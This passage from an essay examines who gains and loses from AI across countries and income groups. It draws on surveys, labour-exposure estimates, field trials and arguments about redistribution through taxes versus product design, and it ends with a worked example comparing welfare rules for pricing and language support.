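A country's average can rise while only its office workers benefit. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular users of Claude. Roughly 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. The report also found that work conversations involving tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much text as those involving tasks from the worst-paid third. Anthropic inferred the occupation from the task, so it couldn't tell whether a marketing manager or the manager's assistant was asking.

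In a survey of Claude users, people early in their careers were the most worried about losing their jobs, and people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Delegating may improve people's prospects, or people with good prospects may delegate more. The survey left out anyone who had stopped using Claude, including people who had lost the job they used it for.

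OpenAI estimates its users' gender from their first names. People with typically feminine names now account for most ChatGPT use worldwide, but men dominate in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. An evaluator who looked only at the worldwide figure would miss the women in these countries, who are likely to be among the worst off.

Geographical averages can mislead in the same way. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude use per person was becoming more equal across US states, and would be equal within two to five years if the trend continued. Even then, poor residents of every state could be using it much less than rich ones.

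None of these figures measures how well off users were beforehand or what they gained. Anthropic found that coursework use of Claude is highest in the countries with the lowest GDP per person, though work is the most common use overall. Coursework use includes asking for an explanation, which may help a student learn more, and having Claude write the essay, which may mean the student learns less. Usage data also leave out people harmed by someone else's misuse of a model.

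They also leave out some of the people who benefit. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how a team from the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers in Burkina Faso into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed that over 6,000 women had visited the clinics during pregnancy, but health workers had attended only 1,762 births. If the team fixes this problem, women who have never used a chatbot will be among the main beneficiaries. So far, though, the company has reported only that the team found the problem and is still working on it.

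Many of the poorest people still can't use AI directly. Almost a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two thirds lack reliable internet access, according to the World Bank (2026). The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone. Improving a model without changing its price doesn't directly help people who can't connect to it.

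### Jobs at risk and jobs that could improve

AI can also affect people through their work, whether or not they choose to use it. The World Bank estimated how many jobs generative AI puts at risk of automation and how many it could make meaningfully more productive.

| | Jobs at risk | Jobs that could become more productive | Improved jobs per job at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low- and middle-income countries | 4.5% | 16.2% | 3.6 |
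| High-income countries | 14.2% | 18.7% | 1.3 |

On these numbers, poorer countries have nearly as much to gain as rich ones and much less to lose. But losing a job usually hurts a person more than becoming more productive helps. Assuming every prediction in the table came true, total well-being among these workers would fall in poorer countries if the harm from a lost job were more than 3.6 times the benefit from an improved one. In rich countries, the threshold would be 1.3 times. The calculation leaves out customers, who may get cheaper services, and employers, who may keep much of the gain.

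The estimates also describe what is technically possible. Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides* summarises a background study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO) for the Bank's report. In poorer countries, workers in jobs at risk are often already online, so their employers could replace them fairly quickly. Many workers who could gain have no reliable internet access. If only half of those who could gain were able to connect, the ratio for poorer countries would drop from 3.6 to 1.8.

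The study also found that the jobs most at risk in developing countries are often relatively good ones. Clerical and administrative work has given many people there, especially women and the young, a way into decent employment. These workers are usually better off than farmers in the same country, so a prioritarian who considered only their present position would give their losses less weight than a farmer's. But someone who loses an office job may become as poor as the farmer, and their losses should count for more as they become poorer. A sufficientarian would ask whether they still have enough. The risk of falling into poverty is greater where few workers have unemployment insurance, and the World Bank reports that social insurance coverage in developing countries is generally low.

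Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimated how exposed 141 countries are to AI. They gave each occupation an exposure score, which reflects how much of its working time current AI could save, and averaged the scores across each country's workers:

national exposure = the sum of (share of workers in an occupation × that occupation's exposure score).

A country's exposure is the average of its workers' scores, so if half were clerks with a score of 0.5 and half were farmers with a score of 0.1, national exposure would be 0.3. Actual national scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. Office and other knowledge-intensive work accounts for 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, where 73% of workers are in agriculture. AI is therefore unlikely to replace most of the world's poorest workers soon, but it is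 also unlikely to make them much more productive.

Women are more exposed to AI than men in 126 of the 138 countries where Murugan and colleagues could compare them, mostly because more women work in offices and sales. India and Pakistan are exceptions because more of the working women there are in farming or household businesses.

A country can also be exposed to AI's effects through the money its citizens send home from abroad. Remittances from Russia equal 37% of Tajikistan's GDP, so a Tajik family could lose income if AI replaced workers in Moscow. Remittances equal about a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80% of that money comes from the United States. An evaluator who counted only effects on American residents would miss the families receiving this money, who may be poorer than the workers who send it.

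Exposure scores are a rough guide. Murugan and colleagues used scores based on ratings of tasks in Polish job descriptions. Applying these scores to other countries assumes that people with the same occupation do similar work everywhere. But the ILO and World Bank study found that people in poorer countries often use computers less and do more routine or manual tasks than people with the same job title elsewhere, which limits what they can gain from AI. Murugan and colleagues showed, with data from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, that countries with higher exposure use more AI. This confirms that AI suits office work, but it doesn't show what share of jobs AI will destroy or improve.

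Evidence of actual job losses is more limited. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced workers much more in high-income countries than in poorer ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. These sectors might have grown anyway, and some of their workers may still have lost jobs. If the pattern is real, most job losses so far have fallen on people who are well off by world standards, though some may now be among the worst off in their own countries.

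The gains may be concentrated in rich countries too. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones if exposure and adoption stay as they are. *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, 2026), published in November by the National Bureau of Economic Research, examines whether growth from AI will spread to poorer countries. The answer matters more to prioritarians than the number of jobs at risk, because even a small increase in income can greatly improve the life of someone very poor.

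### Trials in a call centre and among small businesses

Field trials come closer to showing who gains, because researchers can compare people who get a tool with similar people who don't. Five well-known studies from 2023 to 2025 cover business, education and health. The weaker participants clearly lost in only one of them. But the tools tested are not a random sample of AI products. Researchers tend to test tools they expect to work, and all five studies used models that are now old.

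In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. The agents' employer, a software company, gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average than those still waiting for it. Newer and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant had learned from past chats which replies worked well, so it probably passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else.

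This result may favour the worse off less than it seems to, because a novice in a call centre is not necessarily worse off than an experienced colleague. The novice may be a young graduate from a comfortable family. The study also measured output, and higher output mostly benefits the employer and its customers unless pay rises too. If each agent can handle more issues, the company may also need fewer agents. Murugan and colleagues warn that a change of this size would be especially disruptive in India and the Philippines, where call centres employ many people. A trial inside one company can't detect that disruption, because the people who lose out include those the company never hires.

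The study in which weaker participants lost took place in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly assigned 640 small-business owners to get either a standard business guide or an AI business adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp and ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI. After several months, the adviser had made no difference on average to revenue and profits. But owners whose businesses were doing well at the start did about 15% to 20% better with it, depending on the version of the paper, and those whose businesses were struggling did about 8% to 10% worse.

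Both groups asked for advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder problems, which may explain why the advice hurt them. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the researchers found the pattern by exploring the chat records afterwards. Splitting 640 people into groups also makes the estimates less precise. Still, the three rules can lead to different judgments of a result like this.

Suppose the stronger of two owners earns three times as much as the weaker one, both live on their profits, and the adviser raises the stronger owner's profits by 15% and lowers the weaker one's by 8%. Their total profit rises. If well-being increases with the logarithm of income, total well-being rises too, because the gain is about 0.14 and the loss about 0.08. With the *Green Book*'s elasticity of 1.3, the gain is still larger than the loss. The two are equal at an elasticity of about 1.4. At 2,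 the value implied by the World Bank's Prosperity Gap, the loss is twice the gain.

A utilitarian who is confident that the elasticity is 1 would therefore offer the adviser to both owners. A prioritarian who agreed about the elasticity would reject it if they gave enough extra weight to the weaker owner's loss. A sufficientarian would reject it if the weaker owner was below the line and the stronger one above it. All three would prefer a version that helped both owners, or at least one that gave no advice on problems it couldn't handle. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, so they may give struggling owners better advice, but only a new trial could show whether they do.

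### Trials in schools and clinics

AI tutoring has produced some of the more encouraging results. The World Bank reports meaningful improvements in learning and skills from programmes in several countries. In Ghana, Owen Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, an AI maths tutor that works over WhatsApp, with about 1,000 pupils in grades 3 to 9 at 11 schools. Pupils with access could use it for two half-hour sessions a week, in addition to their normal maths lessons. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) reports that after eight months their scores had improved by about 0.37 standard deviations more than those of pupils without it, a gain that would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile. Some of the gain may have come from the extra weekly hour of maths, which a human tutor or a workbook could also have filled.

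In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested an after-school programme in which secondary-school students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot running on GPT-4. A lottery decided who could take part. After six weeks, participants scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 higher on the English part. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) reports that students at every level of ability benefited, but that girls and students with better earlier marks gained the most.

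If nobody in the class loses, this programme is better than doing nothing under all three rules, even if it widens the gap between strong and weak students. But the rules may rank the next steps differently. A school with money for one improvement could give the strongest students more time with the chatbot or pay a teacher to help the weakest. If the strong students would gain more, a utilitarian would choose the chatbot, while a prioritarian might choose the teacher. A trial that compares a tool only with no tool can't settle that choice.

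Neither trial included children who don't go to school, and many schools lack the electricity or internet access needed to run the programmes. A developer should therefore not expect the same average gain across a whole country.

The largest of the five studies covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 primary-care clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company. Robert Korom and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, report the results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). An AI tool checked clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them about possible mistakes, but left the decisions to them. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

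It is less clear that patients became healthier. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover anyway, so even a useful tool may have little effect on this measure. The tool may also have prevented a few very serious mistakes, which would matter a great deal but be hard to detect. People too poor or too far away to visit a clinic could not benefit.

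### From test scores and error rates to well-being

The Nairobi study is unusual in following up patients. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Many of the rest may have other legitimate aims, such as checking whether a program can read an X-ray, but an accurate reading won't help a patient whose clinic has no treatment to offer. The World Bank concludes that few AI health interventions have been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale use.

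An evaluator who wants to compare a maths tutor in Ghana with a clinical tool in Kenya needs a common unit for test scores and medical errors. Health economists could convert prevented errors into quality-adjusted life years if they knew how serious the errors were. A missed case of pneumonia and an unnecessary vitamin prescription both count as one error, but the first can shorten a life by decades. Economists could also estimate how much a better maths score adds to a child's future earnings, and how much those earnings add to well-being. Each step adds uncertainty, and the final figure may depend more on the assumptions than on the trial results.

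Even a perfect conversion would leave out how well off each person was at the start, which prioritarians and sufficientarians need to know. The researchers in Kenya and Nigeria came closest when they reported results separately for struggling businesses and weaker students, but students' marks may not reflect how well off they are, since a student with excellent marks may be hungry. Identifying the poorest people is also difficult. The World Bank describes a programme in Bangladesh that applied algorithms to mobile phone data to try to find people in need of assistance, and judges that the method is not yet a solution.

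Researchers could cheaply fill part of this gap by asking participants at the start and end of a trial how satisfied they are with their lives, along with a few questions about income and health, and reporting the results by starting level. The answers would be imprecise, and many tools would have effects too small to show up. But a serious loss among the people who started lowest would be easier to notice than it is now, when a trial may report only the average.

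## Whether AI developers or governments should correct for inequality

When a trial shows that an AI tool helps rich users far more than poor ones, its developer could redesign it to help the poor more, even if the total benefit falls. Many economists would instead advise the developer to choose the version with the largest total benefit and let the government redistribute it through taxes and transfers, such as welfare payments. If they are right, developers need not choose between the three rules, because the government should make that choice when it sets taxes.

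### Why taxes may be the better tool

*Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) made this argument about government programmes. Suppose a government can fund one of two AI tools, Expert or Helper, which cost the same. Expert is worth $100 a year to each high earner and $20 to each low earner. Helper is worth $10 a year to each high earner and $60 to each low earner. The two groups are the same size.

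| | High earner | Low earner | Left over for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | $10 | $60 | $0 |
| Expert | $100 | $20 | $0 |
| Expert, with new taxes | $10 | $60 | $50 |
| Expert, with new taxes and the surplus shared | $35 | $85 | $0 |

The government funds Expert, raises each high earner's tax by $90 and pays each low earner $40. Everyone is now exactly as well off as with Helper, and the government has $50 left for each pair of one high earner and one low earner. If it splits this equally between them, both are better off than with Helper.

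Expert with the new taxes discourages work no more than Helper does, even though taxes are higher. A low earner who becomes a high earner loses $50 of benefit with Helper and also loses $50 with Expert and the new taxes, so the reward for earning more is the same.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) applied this reasoning to legal rules in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*. Suppose high earners pay 30% income tax, and an inefficient law takes another 1% of their income for the poor. If the government replaces that law with an efficient one and raises the tax to 31%, high earners still keep 69 cents of each extra dollar and the poor still get their 1%, but the waste from the old law is gone. In another example, courts charge rich people more for the accidents they cause and poor people less, so the rich take too much care and the poor too little, which wastes $250 per person.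 Switching to an efficient rule and a steeper income tax leaves everyone as well off as before and raises revenue from $8,000 to $8,250 per person.

The argument works for all three rules. Hylland and Zeckhauser allow the government to maximise the sum of well-being, give extra weight to the worse off, consider only the worst-off person, or guarantee everyone a minimum. With the right taxes, Expert leaves everyone better off than Helper does, so Helper is not the better choice under any of these aims.

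However, the total in this argument is of money, not well-being. Without transfers, a utilitarian could easily prefer Helper, because a dollar usually does more for a low earner. Utilitarians therefore also need the transfers to justify choosing the programme with the larger total, and the argument is an argument against using any distributional weights to choose a programme, including utilitarian ones.

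It also needs strong assumptions. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's model, the government can set the best possible taxes, observes everyone's income without error, and governs a fixed population that can't migrate. Every benefit has a cash equivalent that depends only on income. More recent theory relaxes some of these assumptions. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) finds that governments should sometimes leave markets for goods alone even when people's tastes differ, but only if those tastes meet certain conditions.

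If people with the same income gain different amounts, an income tax can't even out the difference. Hylland and Zeckhauser would then accept a smaller total benefit to spread it more evenly within each income group. This doesn't always favour programmes for the poor. In one of their examples, every available programme reaches only half the people at each income level. They choose the programme that mainly benefits the rich, who are harmed less by the risk of missing out, and compensate the poor through taxes.

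### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Winners and losers from AI often live in different countries. If a US company replaces call-centre workers in Manila with an AI system, the US government can tax the company, but the workers have no claim on US welfare programmes. Their own government may have little to offer. Grigorian warns in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt leaves many developing countries little room for costly AI policies. The same debt limits what they can pay people who lose their jobs.

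Even within one country, the winners may never compensate the losers. *Redistribution For Realists* (Liscow, 2022) describes how the US Department of Transportation valued an hour saved at $25 for bus passengers and $63 for air travellers. In theory, the air traveller can use the hour to earn another $63, and the government can tax this and pass at least $25 to someone poorer. Liscow argues that this transfer mostly doesn't happen. Many Americans think of their earnings as their own and resist redistribution through taxes, though they support help with transport, food and housing. He estimates that the US tax code does only about a ninth of the redistribution that would be needed if it were done through taxes alone. He therefore recommends a little redistribution in many areas of policy, because small departures from the most efficient policy usually cost little.

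Weisbach (2024), in *Redistribution with Political Constraints*, replies that US taxes and transfers have become markedly more progressive over several decades. He argues that taxes need to offset only the combined effect of all laws and other economic changes, so nobody should expect a separate tax change for each new law. He grants that the data can't prove that taxes have done this.

Even if they haven't, Weisbach would keep redistribution out of other laws. Officials who are allowed to bend a law to help the poor could also bend it to help the rich. If power changes hands and each party reverses the other's redistribution, the effects on inequality cancel out but the inefficiencies add up. Similarly, an AI company that is allowed to give up some total benefit for fairness could use that freedom to favour its investors or its home country. But Weisbach's conclusions concern the contemporary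 United States, which has a large tax and transfer system that could respond. No comparable system transfers money from American taxpayers to call-centre workers in Manila.

Money also can't make up for every loss. If someone dies in an attack that a model made easier, no later payment helps that person. People can also die because they lack a technology that already exists. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. A tax on their profits could not have compensated the women and babies who died in births that forceps would have made safer. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its 1959 three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

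### Mandate and knowledge

These failures show that governments may not correct for inequality, but not that companies should. Korinek and Balwit imagine an altruist who runs an AI system for the good of society. If the altruist is wrong about what society wants, or society changes its mind, the "supposed altruist would become a dictator". The risk is greatest where no democratic process can correct the mistake. A company's users in a hundred countries can't vote out its management for redistributing too much or too little, as voters can with a government.

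Companies also know less than tax authorities about who is poor. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to estimate even basic facts such as users' gender or occupation. A student discount would help some people from rich families and miss poor people who have left school. Kaplow and Shavell make a similar point about courts. Even if plaintiffs are poorer than defendants on average, a rule that favours plaintiffs will sometimes take money from the poorer side.

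Still, a developer that maximises total benefit has no more of a mandate than one that corrects for inequality, since nobody voted for either rule. Most companies pursue profit instead, which leaves out many effects on other people. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. If a recommendation system polarises politics and this dismays its operator, the system is not directly aligned, because its goal was too narrow. If the operator learns of the effect and carries on, the system is directly aligned but not socially aligned. The economists' advice is meant for a developer that already counts such harms.

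Since no society agrees on everything, Korinek and Balwit set a more modest practical standard: a system is socially aligned if it never makes a choice that people generally agree is worse than an alternative. This gives developers a limited mandate. Korinek and Balwit think almost everyone would oppose building a superhuman AI that displaces all human labour unless people first had enough to live on. A company that respects this sufficientarian condition imposes no controversial view. Surveys show much less agreement about how much extra weight the worse off should get, so a company that chooses that weight has a weaker claim to act for society.

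### Does everyone have a claim to benefit?

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh argue that companies owe the public more than this. They hold that everyone in the world has a claim to material benefits from advanced technology, not merely to an opportunity to benefit. Their five arguments differ in whether this claim ends once people's basic needs are met.

| Argument | Why people have a claim | Does it end once basic needs are met? |
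|---|---|---|
| Human rights | They need the technology to get essentials such as food, health care and education | Yes |
| Global benefit | Sharing it would do great good at relatively little cost | No |
| Circumstances of birth | It is unfair that birthplace does so much to determine how people's lives go | No, it lasts as long as luck makes life chances unequal |
| Tree of knowledge | Developers draw on knowledge, labour and public investment from around the world | No, it depends on contribution, not need |
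| Global economic institutions | The rules of the world economy are unjust to many people | That depends on what justice requires |

The human rights argument is the closest to sufficientarianism. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect its threshold to rise if AI makes better health and education possible. But they concede that people don't yet need most ordinary uses of AI to secure their rights. For now, this argument gives people a stronger claim to an AI system that predicts floods than to a general chatbot.

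The strictest form of the global benefit argument holds, as many utilitarians do, that everyone must bring about the best possible outcome. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a milder principle, that we should do something extraordinarily good if we can do it at little cost to ourselves. Critics may deny that the cost is small, since advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that it is small compared with the possible gains, but acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost also matters.

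The argument from birth is egalitarian, not prioritarian, because the objection is to the gap between people's chances. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country.

The tree of knowledge argument adds a different kind of reason because it is based on people's contributions, which play no part in the three rules. It is also the hardest argument to extend to everyone, since a farmer on a remote island may have contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace all the contributions, so the practical course is to share the benefits with everyone. This is a reason to give everyone some of the benefits, but it doesn't show that the shares should be equal.

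How much correction the argument from economic institutions supports depends on what global justice requires. Some philosophers think it requires only that everyone has enough, in which case the argument would support no correction beyond that point. Others think it requires equal opportunity across the world, which would take far more.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply these arguments to "technologists", a term that covers investors, managers and policymakers as well as engineers. On one common view, states have the first duty to secure human rights, but when they fail, the duty passes to whoever can help. Technologists should do at least their fair share, and may have to do more when others do too little. They also have reason to help because they profit from public knowledge and global supply chains. They may still earn more from an invention than others do, as long as they don't keep all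 the benefits.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that developers should share technology, rather than leave it to governments to transfer money, partly because governments are not transferring enough. If governments did, developers would have less to do. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also leave open how people should benefit, whether through free or subsidised access, ordinary sales at prices that don't exclude many people, or a share of the profits. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with Kaplow and Shavell's, provided the transfers reach everyone, including people abroad.

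### Windfall commitments, token taxes and a global fund

A windfall commitment is a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention a proposal for a "Windfall Trust", which would use a percentage of the returns from advanced AI to benefit everyone alive. Such a trust could pay people in any country without requiring an international tax system. The company pays nothing unless it makes such profits, so the promise should do little to discourage investment. But AI could put many people out of work without producing a windfall, if competition forces companies to pass most of the gains to customers through lower prices. And unless the commitment is legally binding, a company may abandon it when it becomes expensive.

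*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes research into a tax on the use of AI models. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply to sales to final consumers but not to sales between businesses. Each country would tax AI use by people there, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue, and companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving their data centres. Cloud providers would check the number of tokens, although reliable methods for doing this from outside a model don't yet exist. Companies that run models on their own hardware would be harder to tax.

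A token tax would help poor countries less than it may seem. At the same rate and prices, a tax on Claude would raise roughly 23 times as much per working-age person in Singapore as in Nigeria, because people in Singapore use Claude that much more. If AI companies raised prices to cover the tax, Nigeria's tax revenue would come from Nigerian users rather than from abroad. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that higher prices could exclude users who can barely afford the service. When a US company replaces workers in Manila with AI, the US government would collect any tax on that use.

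Kaplow and Shavell argue that a tax on a particular good, such as yachts, is less efficient than an income tax because it also changes how much of the good people buy, but more efficient than distorting a legal rule. By the same reasoning, a tax on AI would usually be worse than an income tax but better than making AI less useful to rich customers. Korinek and Balwit also see a role for taxing AI when it harms others. For example, a government could tax excessive automation instead of banning it, and pay the money to workers who lose their jobs.

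António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a global fund for AI, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. Such a fund could spend money where people need it most, even in countries whose people use little AI, so it would avoid the main weakness of the token tax. But governments or companies would have to contribute, and the richest of them would gain the least. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services, many of which American companies provide, and Irwin and colleagues expect similar resistance to token taxes. They suggest that a group of countries act together, as the EU did when it regulated data protection.

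### Will the transfers follow?

The choice between Expert and Helper depends mostly on how likely the transfers are. Suppose the high earner has $50,000 a year, the low earner has $1,000, and well-being rises with the logarithm of income. A utilitarian should choose Expert only if the chance that the government makes the transfers in the table is above about 60%. For someone who cares only about the low earner's expected gain, the threshold is about 62%. The two thresholds are almost the same because the income gap is so wide, as is common between countries. With incomes of $150,000 and $50,000, as in the levee example, the utilitarian's threshold falls to about 23%, while the threshold for someone who cares only about the low earner stays at 62%.

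In the United States, researchers could compare the incomes of groups that AI has harmed before and after taxes and transfers. Weisbach's point about combined effects makes this difficult, because the government may compensate people through a general tax change with no visible connection to AI. The test is simpler across borders, since so few payments exist that could compensate the people harmed. Before a launch, a developer can ask whether any law or binding contract requires the winners to pay, how much, and to whom.

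The answer may also change over time. Irwin and colleagues worry that if governments come to get most of their revenue from AI instead of workers' wages, they will have less reason to look after their citizens, as has happened in some oil-rich states. This did not happen in Norway, whose methods of taxing oil companies they recommend copying. But if they are right, governments become less likely to make transfers just as more people need them, which is a reason to write transfers into law early. They suggest passing a token tax early but collecting it only once AI brings transformative growth, so people who lose their jobs before then would get nothing from it.

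## Applying the three rules to price, language and regional availability

When an AI model raises few safety concerns, its developer mainly has to decide what to charge, which languages to support and where to offer the service. These decisions matter most to people whom taxes and transfers are unlikely to reach.

### What companies offer now

In most countries, anyone with a smartphone and an internet connection can use a capable chatbot for free. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, the free version of ChatGPT and the cheap Go plan allow unlimited everyday text chats. Customers who pay more get better models and more use of tools. Go includes the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Luna but not the more advanced GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists a top plan with extra-fast models for $500 a month, about a hundred times the price of Go in India.

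In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways in which people's access to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) can differ: whether people can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. A free chatbot narrows the first difference, but expensive plans widen the other two.

ChatGPT Go spread from India to 170 other countries in about five months, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). It launched at 300 pesos a month in the Philippines and 1,400 rupees a month in Pakistan, both roughly $5, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT Go launches in Philippines, Pakistan & 14 more countries*. That is still a heavy expense for a poor customer. At $5 a month, a subscription costs 6% of an annual income of $1,000, while the US price of $8 a month is about 0.2% of an annual income of $50,000.

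Some cheaper plans provide a different product. *Cursor's $7 India plan runs on its own AI models* (Popa, 2026) describes a coding tool that costs Indian customers a third of the usual price because it uses the company's own models instead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Other offers are temporary. OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go from November 2025, after which the plan renews at the normal price unless they cancel (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026). An evaluator should count one year of benefits for someone who then stops using the plan, and subtract the charges for someone who forgets to cancel.

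A cheaper plan for a poorer country may leave nobody worse off, if new customers pay at least what it costs to serve them and existing customers keep the same service. The three rules can conflict only when the plan needs a subsidy or uses computing power that would have served someone else.

OpenAI offers ChatGPT in very poor countries such as Afghanistan, Burundi and South Sudan, but not in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba or Venezuela, so poverty alone doesn't explain regional restrictions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company also blocks people who use payment methods from unsupported countries, so a Venezuelan living in Colombia could lose access by paying with a Venezuelan bank card.

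Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives legal, regulatory and security reasons for regional limits. Anthropic argues that China can force companies under its control to share data or work with its intelligence services, so it also barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. These reasons concern governments and the companies they control, but a ban on a whole country also excludes ordinary people, some of them very poor. All three rules require an evaluator to consider what those people lose. If the law leaves a developer any choice, the developer should ask whether a narrower limit, such as one based on ownership, would prevent most of the harm.

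People without smartphones have fewer options. OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT* describes a service that people in the United States and Canada can reach by ordinary phone call for 30 free minutes a month. African companies offer similar services where smartphones are less common. According to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026), customers of the phone company MTN can call an AI assistant from a basic phone and speak any of four languages.

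### Comparing access plans step by step

A developer can compare plans like these in five steps:

1. List everyone the options could affect, including people who don't use the product. Divide them into groups whose members have similar starting levels and similar gains.
2. Estimate each group's starting well-being level, for example from surveys of life satisfaction, income and health.
3. Estimate each group's gain or loss. For users, multiply the number of people by the share who can and will use the product, then by the average gain per user.
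4. Score each option under each rule.
5. Vary the priority parameter, the sufficiency line and the least certain estimates, and report where the best option changes.

Suppose a company has a fixed budget and two ways to spend it. The first option, Upgrade, would make its paid model stronger. The second, Languages, would improve its free model in several low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training a model. All the numbers below are invented. The gains are small because a software update rarely changes a life much.

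| Group | People | Starting level | Gain per person from Upgrade | Gain per person from Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 10 million | 80 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Interpreters in the new languages | 100,000 | 50 | 0 | −2 |
| Speakers with smartphones | 20 million | 40 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Speakers without smartphones | 20 million | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Upgrade adds 6 million units of well-being (10 million × 0.6). Languages adds 4 million for speakers with smartphones and takes 0.2 million from interpreters, who lose work, so it adds 3.8 million overall. A utilitarian chooses Upgrade.

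Because the gains are small, a prioritarian can multiply each one by the Atkinson weight at the person's starting level. The weights here are scaled so that a unit for a subscriber counts as 1. At a priority parameter of 1, the weight is 2 for a speaker with a smartphone and 1.6 for an interpreter. Languages then scores 4 × 2 − 0.2 × 1.6, or about 7.7 million.

| Rule | Upgrade | Languages | Better option |
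|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain, in millions of units | 6.0 | 3.8 | Upgrade |
| Weighted gain, priority parameter 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 | Upgrade |
| Weighted gain, priority parameter 1 | 6.0 | 7.7 | Languages |
| Reduction in total shortfall, line at 30 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Reduction in total shortfall, line at 50 | 0 | 3.8 | Languages |
| Reduction in total shortfall, line at 90 | 6.0 | 3.8 | Upgrade |
| Extra people below a line at 50 | 0 | 100,000 | Upgrade |

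The prioritarian's answer changes at a parameter of about 0.65, where a unit for a speaker with a smartphone counts almost 1.6 times as much as a unit for a subscriber. A sufficientarian who adds up shortfalls chooses Languages if the line is between 40 and about 80. One who counts people below a line at 50 rejects Languages, because it pushes the interpreters below the line and lifts nobody over it. That seems a poor reason to deny 20 million worse-off people a benefit, though it may justify helping the interpreters find other work.

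The estimated gains can matter as much as the choice of rule. If Languages gave each speaker with a smartphone more than 0.31 units, instead of the estimated 0.2, even a utilitarian would choose it. If it gave less than about 0.16, a prioritarian with a parameter of 1 would choose Upgrade. The two disagree only when the gain is between those figures, so the company may learn more from measuring it in a small trial than from a long debate about which parameter to use.

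How the company groups people also matters. The average level of all 40 million speakers is 30, but those who would use the new languages are at 40. If the company used the overall average, a parameter of 1 would give their gains a third too much weight. The company would be crediting itself for helping people without smartphones, who get nothing from either option.

### Average scores and badly served languages

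Developers also apply a welfare rule when they choose between models by test score. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, write social welfare as

welfare = the average over all people of *w*(*x*) × *u*(*x*),

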